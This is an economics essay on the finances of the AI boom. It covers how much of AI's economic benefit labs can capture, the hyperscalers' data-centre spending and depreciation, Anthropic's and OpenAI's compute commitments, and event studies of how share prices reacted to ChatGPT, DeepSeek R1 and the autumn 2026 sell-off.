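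Egan and colleagues found that consumers want AI but are very sensitive to price and don't much mind which company provides it. Only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the provider, were still paying for the same service a year later, which is lower than for many other subscriptions. If 45% stayed each year, a lab would keep 9 of every 100 customers after three years. Switching also increased around major model releases, so customers seem to follow the best model. Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers will probably keep a large share of the benefit unless models come to differ much more in quality.

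Developers switch easily too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models through one connection. The average account used more than five models, and 70% of users bought from at least two providers. But people choose OpenRouter because they want to switch, and it handles only about 2% of global AI use. Large businesses with custom software and long contracts may be much more loyal. Anthropic's older customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, which would be unlikely if anyone could easily replace its product.

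Open-weight models put a ceiling on the price of closed models, even when few people use the open ones. Suppose a successful answer is worth $10 to a customer. A closed model succeeds 90% of the time and an open one 80%, and the open model costs 50 cents per attempt to run. The closed model is worth $1 more per attempt, so its maker can charge at most $1.50. If the open model improves to 88%, the ceiling drops to 70 cents, even though the closed model hasn't changed. On a task where success is worth $1,000, the same two-point advantage is worth $20 per attempt. A lab with a small lead can therefore earn a lot from the most valuable work, such as software development or drug research, while its ordinary chatbot business becomes a commodity.

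The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, but most customers haven't switched to them. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI chose open models in March 2026, and that a similarly small share of businesses paid for platforms associated with them. Open models have recently become much more popular on services such as OpenRouter, whose customers tend to use AI heavily, so this may be an early sign of a wider shift. Customers have probably been slow to switch largely because of reliability, security and convenience, which labs can also charge for.

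Costs are also falling quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, an answer that costs 90 cents to produce today would cost 30 cents next year and 10 cents the year after. If only one lab had this improvement, it could keep the saving as profit. When all the leading labs improve at a similar pace, competition forces them to pass most of the saving on to customers, as Anthropic's price cuts this autumn suggest. The labs can avoid this for a while by selling a new model that does things the old one couldn't, but then they have to keep paying to develop new models.

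### Who gains from scarce chips

A shortage of chips protects labs from some of this competition. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it for millions of customers takes computing capacity. When that capacity is scarce, sellers don't need to cut prices to the cost of serving each customer.

The profit from the shortage may go to the owners of the chips rather than the labs, though. Suppose an hour on a group of chips lets a lab sell $100 of services and the lab's other costs are $10. If several labs want the same chips, they will bid the rent up towards $90, and nearly all the profit goes to the owner of the chips. A lab that signed a contract at $50 before the shortage keeps $40 an hour until the contract ends. This helps explain why labs accept huge long-term commitments, and why Anthropic's short-term computing was so expensive in the third quarter.

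Wang and Chen find the same split between kinds of AI company. Leading chip makers earn "bottleneck rents", the extra profit from controlling something scarce, while start-ups that build applications on other companies' models face rivals selling nearly the same product. Some of the chip makers' gains come from people who may not use AI at all. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that AI demand has raised chip prices and that consumers are now paying more for electronics as a result.

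These profits depend on the chip shortage, so they should fall when chip makers build more factories. The labs would then keep more of the benefit only if they didn't have to cut their own prices, and labs with similar models probably would have to.

Workers could keep part of the gain through higher pay. Their share of American national income was at a record low in September, according to Roytburg. But if Daco is right that the recent productivity gains predate AI, that low is little evidence of how the gains from AI will be divided.

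### What a trillion-dollar price requires

The table uses these estimates to connect AI's benefits to share prices. It shows the labs' combined profit if they keep 2%, 10% or 30% of three possible yearly benefits. The smallest benefit is Furman's rough estimate for the United States so far. The largest is based on his comment to 冯 that growth in output per hour might rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year. If AI caused all of that increase, output after ten years would be about 10% higher than otherwise, or $3.5 trillion a year in an economy of today's size.

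| Yearly benefit | Profit at 2% | Profit at 10% | Profit at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $170 billion | $3.4 billion | $17 billion | $51 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| $3.5 trillion | $70 billion | $350 billion | $1.05 trillion |

With a 9% discount rate and profits that grow by 4% a year, a company worth $1 trillion must pay its owners $50 billion next year. If AI produced a benefit of $1 trillion a year, AI companies would therefore be worth a total of $400 billion if they kept 2% of it as profit, $2 trillion if they kept 10% and $6 trillion if they kept 30%. The share they keep matters as much as the size of the benefit, and economists know much less about it.

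Today's measured benefit would justify a $1 trillion price only if the labs kept about 30% of it, so investors must be counting on much larger benefits later. The later the profits begin, the larger they must be to justify the same price. If they begin in eleven years, they must be about $118 billion in their first year to justify a price of $1 trillion today.

Anthropic's diluted value in early December and OpenAI's target add up to about $3.4 trillion. On the same assumptions, the two labs would need about $400 billion of profit in the first year to justify that value, or 11% to 12% of the $3.5 trillion benefit. That is about five times the share Nordhaus found. The labs also sell abroad, and if the rest of the world gained as much as the United States, the required share would fall to about 6%. But Google, SpaceX, any new rivals and chip suppliers would want part of the same profit.

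## Whether sales can repay the data centres

AI sales have to cover the cost of the data centres before shareholders can earn the profits needed to justify today's share prices. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are the largest hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they expect their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, now mainly data centres and chips) to total $720–740 billion in 2026.

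| | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. The research firm TrendForce follows nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese ones, and forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and over $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Wang and Chen report that Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to reach $1.6 trillion only in 2031, though TrendForce's totals also include spending unrelated to AI.

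This spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash their operations generate minus capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon's operations generated $168 billion in the twelve months to September, but its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier (Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026)). If the four do spend $1 trillion next year, their operations will have to generate about $260 billion more to keep free cash flow where it is. Otherwise it will fall, and they may need to draw on savings or borrow.

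Besides this year's record bond issues, the hyperscalers rely on some financing that stays off their books. Meta, for example, is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors and lenders must provide the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029.

### The repayment sum

Suppose the four companies want to recover their money with a 10% annual return, in equal yearly amounts, while the equipment lasts:

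yearly cash needed = spending × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−years)

For $740 billion, this comes to about $195 billion a year over five years or $120 billion a year over ten. Doubling the life doesn't halve the yearly amount, because investors also want a return on money that stays tied up for longer. Both figures are cash left after paying for power, staff and other running costs. If we assume those costs take 40% of sales, the companies would need $325 billion of sales a year to have $195 billion left.

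Not all of the $740 billion is for AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots and satellites. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for only about 65% of the company's spending in the third quarter. Google says that most of its spending supports AI. AI spending is hard to separate from other spending because the same building can house AI chips and ordinary cloud servers. If three-quarters of the total were for AI, AI would have to bring in $146 billion a year over five years.

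The buildings also outlast the chips. Google spends about 65% of its technical budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% on data centres, whose parts last between seven and 40 years. The last column of the table is based on that split for all four companies and an assumed life of 20 years for the data centres.

| Life of chips and servers | Yearly cash needed if everything lasts that long | Yearly cash needed if 35% goes on 20-year buildings |
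|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $298 billion | $224 billion |
| 5 years | $195 billion | $157 billion |
| 6 years | $170 billion | $141 billion |
| 10 years | $120 billion | $109 billion |

Repayment also depends on how much of the time the chips are rented. A $40,000 chip that lasts five years must bring in about $10,550 a year after running costs. That is $1.20 per rented hour if customers rent it every hour of the year, or $2.41 if they rent it half the time.

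These figures cover one year's spending. Another $1 trillion in 2027, also recovered over five years, would add $264 billion a year and bring the annual total to about $459 billion.

### How long chips keep earning

AI chips rarely break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from an American research cluster, where operators replaced about 0.4% of one generation of Nvidia chips each year and 0.8% of the next. Google's cloud business withdrew Nvidia's P100 chip this September, nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's withdrew the V100 after eight. But a company that bought a P100 three years after its launch got at most six years from it. Those chips also aged while far less money was going into their replacements.

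An old chip can work perfectly and still earn little. Zeoli argues that a chip makes most of its money early, before better ones arrive. Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $20,000 after running costs in its first year, and 30% less each year after that. At a 10% discount rate, it repays its price by the end of the fourth year, and the fifth and sixth years together add less than $5,000 in present value. If it earned only $15,000 in its first year, it would never repay its price, because its earnings would be worth $37,500 today even if they continued forever (15,000 / (0.10 + 0.30)). Earnings in the first few years therefore matter more than whether the chip lasts six years or nine.

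A shortage of computing power keeps old chips earning money, since customers who can't get new ones will rent what is available. But if a data centre has no spare electricity, its owner may scrap old chips that still make money so that more efficient ones can use the power.

### Depreciation and reported profit

In accounting, depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over its expected life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses if its owner expects it to last four years and $5,000 a year if the owner expects eight. The longer estimate raises reported profit by $5,000 a year for the first four years and lowers it by the same amount for the next four, but doesn't change the owner's cash.

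The hyperscalers spend so much that small changes in how long they assume their equipment will last have a large effect on profit. If the four spend 65% of $740 billion on servers, depreciation on this year's purchases will be $120 billion a year over four years, or $80 billion a year over six. Alphabet raised its 2023 earnings forecast by $3 billion by assuming that its equipment would last a year or two longer, according to Elder, in *Big tech’s $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*. In 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for its equipment.

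Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old chips productive. Rajgopal points out that a chip can work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment isn't worthwhile.

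Cooper (*Hyperscaler depreciation*, 2026) finds the assumed lives reasonable and puts more blame on the accounting rules. One problem is that companies apply a new estimate only to future years. Suppose an owner expects a $40,000 chip to last six years and records a cost of $6,667 a year. After three years, it learns that the chip has only one year left. It does not revise its earlier profits, but records the remaining $20,000 in the fourth year, so the chip's annual cost triples without warning.

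Equal yearly charges can also make profits look too high, even when the assumed life is correct. The chip that earns $20,000 in its first year shows a profit of about $13,300 that year, but by its sixth year it earns about $3,400 and shows a loss. The hyperscalers bought most of their AI chips recently, so most are still in their profitable years. While spending is growing this fast, the companies' reported profits are probably too favourable, as are the price-to-profit ratios that make their shares look reasonably priced.

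### What the labs have promised to pay

Much of the money to repay the hyperscalers is supposed to come from the labs' compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists the signed contracts that AIStockWire could find, at their maximum value. Microsoft, the third-largest buyer, has signed contracts worth up to $71 billion, about a tenth as much as either OpenAI or Anthropic.

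| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total in AIStockWire's list | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Some of the largest contracts | Google, at least $121.3 billion; SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion; Amazon, at least $110.0 billion | Oracle, about $300 billion; Microsoft, about $250 billion; Amazon, about $138 billion |
| Cancellation | $441.7 billion non-cancellable; $218 billion partly cancellable | Mostly undisclosed |

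Anthropic's own total is higher, at $900.9 billion, and also covers leases and other purchases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest mostly spread over the following 15 years.

Anthropic can pay the first year's computing bill. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before its IPO, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). After that, the bills average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Computing took 58% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter. To keep it at that share, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its current rate. It would reach that level in less than a year at last quarter's growth rate, but its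 growth has already slowed sharply.

Anthropic's "non-cancellable" contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require it to pay a combined minimum of $276.2 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, but there are exceptions. Anthropic can leave if a supplier seriously breaches the contract, and it can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The SpaceX contracts are much easier to end. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that from early 2027 either side can end them with 90 days' notice. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $9 billion over the notice period. But SpaceX could also leave, perhaps because another customer had offered more.

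Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that most customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that at the end of June customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it should have a 90% chance of beating. This is cautious, but Anthropic signed many of its largest contracts later, after its sales had soared, and its 10th-percentile forecast may now be much higher.

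Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein estimates that OpenAI's known contracts will cost $614 billion by 2030 and peak at $184 billion a year in 2031, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). OpenAI pays as its suppliers deliver capacity, so delays would reduce or postpone the bills. In a July presentation, OpenAI put its computing and infrastructure costs for 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion, which may include more than the known contracts. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected its free cash flow over those years to total −$278 billion, even with revenue growing from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow by an average of 77% a year to reach that level.

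### From a promise to a backlog to a loan

When a lab signs a contract, the supplier adds the contract to its backlog, the total of orders it has yet to fill. The supplier records revenue only as it delivers. The backlog helps the supplier borrow, because a lender can treat the lab's promised payments as security.

Suppose a lab promises a cloud company $2 billion a year for five years. The company reports a $10 billion backlog, borrows $6 billion at 8% to buy chips and owes its lender $1.5 billion a year. Running costs take another $400 million, which leaves a profit of about $100 million a year. After two years the lab runs out of money, and the best new tenant offers $1 billion a year, which leaves $600 million a year for the lender after running costs. The company still owes $3.9 billion, but three years of those smaller payments, discounted at 8%, are worth about $1.5 billion. The lender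 loses more than half of what it is owed, even though the chips still work.

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that other companies own the leased assets and can finance them because Anthropic has promised to pay.

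Suppliers also lend to Anthropic, a form of circular financing. Broadcom, Google and Amazon have offered it up to $77 billion, based on figures in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Broadcom's share is up to $42 billion to cover chip rent, at 9% interest that Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, $1 billion of rent postponed for five years would grow to $1.54 billion. Google can delay some of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so this money may be unavailable when Anthropic needs it most.

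OpenAI accounts for all of the $300 billion that AIStockWire lists for Oracle. In November Oracle said it had fully funded the contract after raising $20 billion, and that any reports to the contrary were wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). So Oracle has the money to build, but OpenAI still has to pay for what Oracle builds. On 8 October, when the Financial Times reported the lower figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue, Oracle's shares fell 6% and CoreWeave's fell 8%. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rightly treats this as a sequence of events rather than proof that the report caused the falls, but investors have good reason to watch the sales of a supplier's largest customer.

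Moerdler sees little short-term contract risk for the big cloud companies. He worries more about specialised suppliers that borrow at high rates and need to keep their chips rented once the shortage eases.

### How large the revenue gap is

On 4 December the Nasdaq index fell nearly 2% and Nvidia's shares more than 7% as investors questioned whether AI companies could sell enough to cover their infrastructure costs (EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026)).

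The most pessimistic calculation compares the $459 billion a year needed to recover two years of spending with the two leading labs' sales of about $118 billion a year. Even if the labs paid all of that to the data centres' owners, the owners would be $341 billion short each year. If running costs took 40% of sales, the owners would need $765 billion of sales a year, nearly $650 billion more than the labs' current sales.

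This leaves out a lot of revenue, because hyperscalers also rent computing power to other businesses and use AI in their own products, such as advertising. AWS alone has annualised sales of $184 billion, up 39% in a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise sales by about $177 billion, to about $361 billion.

Two more years of investment at AWS's third-quarter pace would cost about $409 billion. To recover that over six years with a 10% return, AWS would need $94 billion a year after running costs. The extra sales would provide this if running costs took less than 47% of them, which is plausible because running costs and depreciation together took 61% of AWS's sales last quarter. But Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" next year. If the investment were 25% higher, running costs would have to stay below 34% of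 the extra sales.

Jassy also told investors that customers take new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. According to 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, AWS has a backlog of $578 billion, more than three years of current sales. The two labs' contracts with Amazon equal 43% of that backlog, so much of it depends on the labs being able to pay. But those contracts bring in only about $28 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms, assuming eight years for OpenAI's. Most of the growth that Jassy predicts would have to come from other customers or from the labs buying more than they have promised.

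The pessimistic and optimistic calculations differ on these assumptions:

| | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that count | The two labs' | All cloud sales, and gains in the hyperscalers' own products |
| Growth | Today's sales | More than 40% a year until 2028 |
| Life of the equipment | Five years | Six years for servers, longer for buildings |
| Rents | Fall as new data centres open | Stay high because capacity stays scarce |
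| Labs' contracts | Depend on new funding | Firm orders |

Sales growth matters far more than how long the chips last. If the chips lasted five years instead of six, AWS would need $108 billion a year instead of $94 billion. If its sales grew by 20% a year instead of 40%, they would rise by only $81 billion in two years, which wouldn't cover the investment even if the data centres cost nothing to run.

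AWS would presumably build less if its sales slowed that much, but hyperscalers can't stop spending immediately. At the end of September, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and had another $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases that had not yet started.

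## Whether share prices track AI capability

Share prices are an imperfect measure of AI's progress. The sales that must pay for the data centres depend partly on what AI models can do. Investors have strong reasons to judge that correctly, and prices change within minutes of new information. But prices also reflect costs, competition, policy and interest rates, and they move only when news differs from what investors expected.

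Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion more if its next model can do a week of office work unsupervised. If investors already see a 90% chance of this, a successful release raises the lab's market value by only $10 billion. If they see a 10% chance, the same model raises it by $90 billion. If they are certain of success and the model manages only three days of work, the shares fall, even though no earlier model could do as much.

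### Which companies gained from ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 surprised most investors, which makes it well suited to an event study. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang asked whether shares rose more at companies whose employees did work that AI could speed up.

Eisfeldt and her colleagues started with 19,265 task descriptions from a US Department of Labor database of occupations. They used an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to assess whether a tool like ChatGPT could at least halve the time each task took without lowering quality. They combined the results into a score for each occupation, then used millions of public employee profiles, from sites such as LinkedIn, to see which occupations each company's staff had. If AI could speed up half the tasks in the jobs of 60% of a company's staff, and a tenth of the tasks in the jobs of the other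 40%, the company's exposure is 34%.

They then followed a portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed fifth of companies and shorted the least exposed fifth. This removes most of the effect of general market movements. If the shares it bought fall by 1% and the shares it shorted fall by 5%, the portfolio gains 4%. In the original version of the paper, the portfolio gained over 0.4% a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and over 9% in total by the end of March 2023. In a revised version, the gain in the first two weeks is 5%.

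The differences between industries are mostly plausible. Exposure made little difference in mining and construction, where much of the work is manual. Financial companies' shares fell overall, but the more exposed companies did much better than the less exposed. In property and rental businesses, the more exposed companies did worse, perhaps because investors expected new competitors to use AI to replace them.

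Investors seem to have expected lower costs rather than higher sales. In *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, the finance professor Olivier Dessaint (2025) notes that analysts raised their profit forecasts for exposed companies but not their sales forecasts. Small savings can raise profit substantially. For example, a company with sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million raises its profit by 18% if it cuts costs by 2%. The revised version of "Generative AI and Firm Values" also finds signs in hiring and profits that AI was replacing labour.

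This is good evidence that investors saw ChatGPT as useful, but two weeks include only about ten trading days. The exposed companies also tended to pay higher wages and own fewer physical assets, so other news that favoured such companies could have raised their share prices. Comparing companies within the same industry reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The timing also makes it harder to use share prices as a measure of capability. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early in 2022, but share prices responded months later, when the public could try it. The gap between exposed companies and others kept widening for several weeks.

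### Shares that move with AI use

Borri and colleagues measured AI use every week rather than relying on a single date. Their records covered 380 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) that passed through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. They calculated weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users, and combined the three into one index that captures what they have in common.

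For each listed American company, they then estimated this relationship over the previous 13 weeks:

share return = constant + a × market return + b × growth in AI use + unexplained movement

The number b is the company's AI exposure. It is positive if, in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast, the shares tend to do better than expected from the market's movement. Each week for 108 weeks, from March 2024 to March 2026, Borri and colleagues sorted the companies by exposure into five groups of about 680 and compared the groups' performance the following week.

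The most exposed group beat the least exposed by an average of 60.4 basis points a week, which compounds to about 37% a year. Outside the weeks when leading developers released major models, the gap was 34.3 basis points, or about 19% a year.

They also ran an event study of 29 major releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over the five trading days after a release, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for company size, recent price gains and other factors that affect returns reduced this to 0.9% and made it less certain. From five days before a release to ten days after, the gap reached about 3.5%, so much of it seems to have appeared before the public could use the model. Shares responded less to 36 releases by other developers.

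The weekly gap has two main explanations. Investors may demand a higher return for owning shares that would suffer if AI disappointed, in which case the gap should continue. Or AI may have repeatedly done better than investors expected, in which case the gap should disappear once their expectations catch up. Few investors would need an extra 37% a year to take on ordinary risk, so better-than-expected progress probably explains much of the gap. If so, share prices reflected some news of AI's progress.

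The result also depended on the kind of AI use. When Borri and colleagues measured exposure using only closed models, the gap was 51.6 basis points a week, compared with 23.0 using only open-weight models, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was also larger for experienced users and long prompts, which is consistent with investors caring most about demanding work on the best models.

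But AI use can grow without any improvement in capability. Weekly use on OpenRouter grew almost 1,400-fold over the period, partly because OpenRouter gained customers. Price cuts can also increase use.

The list of exposed companies is also odd. The advertising software company AppLovin had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, and the vaccine maker Moderna had the lowest. The chip maker AMD also had one of the most negative exposures, and the average for high-technology companies was close to zero. When Borri and colleagues converted their results into scores for occupations, the scores had almost no correlation with existing measures of which jobs AI can do, including the one by Eisfeldt and colleagues. Both studies find that companies "exposed" to AI did better than others, but the exposed companies are probably largely different in each study.

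Noise may explain part of the oddity. Only 13 weekly returns are used to estimate three numbers for each company, including its exposure. Averaging over hundreds of companies helps, but the 95% confidence interval for the main result still runs from about 20 to 100 basis points a week.

The larger problem is that the 108 weeks all fall within one boom. Enthusiasm could have raised both AI use and the price of certain shares. Borri and colleagues checked for this by controlling for the returns on technology shares, chip shares and AI funds, and for Google searches about AI. The gap remained in each test, although controlling for chip shares reduced it to 35.0 basis points and made it much less certain. These checks can't show what would happen in a long slump, when investors might sell the same shares however quickly AI use was growing.

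The results are also weaker outside the United States. The gap averaged 10 basis points a week in other developed markets, and there was no clear gap in emerging ones. In China it was slightly negative but not statistically significant, even though Chinese companies develop many of the leading open-weight models.

### Inferring software productivity from share prices

*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) uses share prices to infer how much more productive AI will make software engineering, one of AI's main commercial uses. According to Borri and colleagues, the paper does this by measuring how strongly each company's shares move with an index of AI shares.

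A simplified example shows how a share price can reveal a productivity gain. A company worth $20 billion spends $1 billion a year on software engineers. AI then lets it get the same work done for 20% less, which saves $200 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent saving of that size is worth $2 billion, so the shares should rise by 10%. An economist who sees only the rise can work backwards to the 20% saving, given some further assumptions:

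| What investors expect | Saving implied by a 10% rise in the shares |
|---|---|
| The company keeps the whole saving for ever | 20% |
| Competition passes half of it to customers | 40% |
| The company keeps all of it, but only for five years | 53% |

The same price can therefore imply a modest improvement in programming or a very large one, depending on value capture.

Software companies' share prices are particularly hard to interpret. AI makes these companies' engineers more productive, but it also helps rivals copy their products and lets customers write their own software. If the lost sales outweigh the savings, the shares fall, and they may fall further as AI gets better at programming. An estimate based on share prices has to separate the effect of lost sales from the savings on engineers. It also has to allow for days when AI shares rise for unrelated reasons, such as a chip shortage.

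Economists can compare such estimates with direct measurements. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares how three generations of AI tools affected the number of "commits", the batches of changes that programmers save. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and software releases by 30%.

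Customers pay for finished software, so a company's profits should follow the 30% more closely than the 180%. Even if investors judged everything correctly, share prices would greatly understate how much AI had improved at writing code.

### Nvidia and the cheap Chinese model

In January 2025, an advance in AI led to a huge fall in the shares of Nvidia, the most important AI chip maker. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, far less than investors thought a leading model required. That figure excluded earlier research and the cost of buying the chips.

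On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in history. Shares in other chip makers and in power companies also fell sharply, while Apple's and Meta's rose.

R1 suggested that developers could build a good model with fewer chips, which is bad for a company that sells chips, such as Nvidia, and good for companies that buy them or want cheap AI in their products. It also suggested that American labs had a smaller lead than investors had thought, and so less power to charge high prices. If investors had been pricing capability alone, Nvidia's shares should have gone up.

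Whether cheaper AI reduces demand for chips depends on how much more customers use it. Suppose a new model needs a tenth as many chips to answer the same number of questions. If customers ask no more questions, chip sales fall by 90%. If they ask ten times as many, chip sales stay the same, and if they ask 20 times as many, chip sales double. On 27 January investors came to think it more likely that demand would fall.

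Later events suggest that investors were too gloomy. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the day after the fall and set a new record in June. Its quarterly revenue roughly doubled, from $39 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 to more than $80 billion in 2026. The fall may still have been rational, because investors in January couldn't know how much demand would grow. But anyone who took it as a sign that AI had stalled would have been wrong about both the technology and the demand for chips.

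DeepSeek published the training cost in December and released R1 on 20 January. Nvidia's shares rose over the next few days, helped by OpenAI's announcement of a $500 billion data centre project. They fell only a week after the release, when DeepSeek's app had become very popular in the United States. As with ChatGPT, the price moved when enough investors noticed the model, rather than when the capability appeared.

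### The sell-off in autumn 2026

AI shares fell again in autumn 2026, while AI was making some of its most impressive advances. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, followed in November.

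The Nasdaq index reached a record in October, and Nvidia was worth about $5.7 trillion early that month. Most of the damage came on a few days:

| Date | Falls | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | CoreWeave 8%, Oracle 6% | Lower figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue |
| 5 November | Nasdaq 5.5%, Nvidia 9.3%, AMD 17.3% | Election support for limits on data centres |
| 20 November | Nasdaq 5.3%, Nvidia 14%, AMD 13.3% | Slower building, scarcer funding, possible export limits, trouble at Nvidia |
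| 4 December | Nasdaq nearly 2%, Nvidia more than 7% | Doubts that AI sales can cover infrastructure costs |

The Nasdaq closed on 5 November in a correction, 11.9% below its record (Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). On 20 November the S&P 500 fell for the seventh day in a row and also entered a correction. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq, was briefly in a bear market (Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off*, 2026).

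None of the reported causes was a decline in AI capability. But reporters usually look for a cause after prices have fallen, so their explanations need checking against the timing and which shares fell most.

The election doesn't explain the timing of the fall in AI shares very well. Americans voted on 3 November, and the next day the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose by 3%, its biggest rise on the day after a midterm election since 1982. AI shares fell on 5 November. Investors may have needed time to learn what local votes and new members of Congress would mean for data centres, but the delay means that something else may have caused the fall.

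The pattern across companies fits better, because limits on new data centres would hurt suppliers of chips and power equipment most. Shares in the power equipment maker GE Vernova fell by 7.5% on 5 November, while shares in Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell by 2% to 4%. These four companies already own many data centres, whose rents could rise if nobody could build more. But they also have large businesses outside AI, so a general loss of confidence in AI would produce a similar pattern. CoreWeave also owns data centre capacity, yet its shares fell by 9.8%, perhaps because it depends on borrowing and rapid growth.

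AppLovin's shares rose 31% the same day after it reported better results than analysts expected. Borri and colleagues had found that, of all the shares in the S&P 500, AppLovin's had the strongest positive link to AI use, while AMD's had one of the strongest negative links. One day's moves in two companies' shares are weak evidence of a pattern, but they show that shares in companies that build AI infrastructure can fall sharply while a company that may profit from using AI does well.

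By 20 November, funding and profits had become a larger part of the explanation. Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, blamed slower data centre construction, less funding for AI projects and slower profit growth at technology companies. These causes reinforce one another. If lenders become more cautious, developers build fewer data centres and buy fewer chips, which lowers chip makers' profits even if customers want as much AI as before. Investors also feared tighter limits on exports of American chips, which would reduce sales without making the chips less useful.

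Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his position after a scandal in early November. Estimates of the fall in Nvidia's shares since then ranged from more than 25% to more than 30%. On 20 November, Nvidia fell 14%, while AMD and Micron fell by an average of 13.6%. If that average shows what happened to chip makers generally, only about 0.4 percentage points of Nvidia's fall that day came from its own news. This comparison would miss any effect of Huang's departure on the whole industry.

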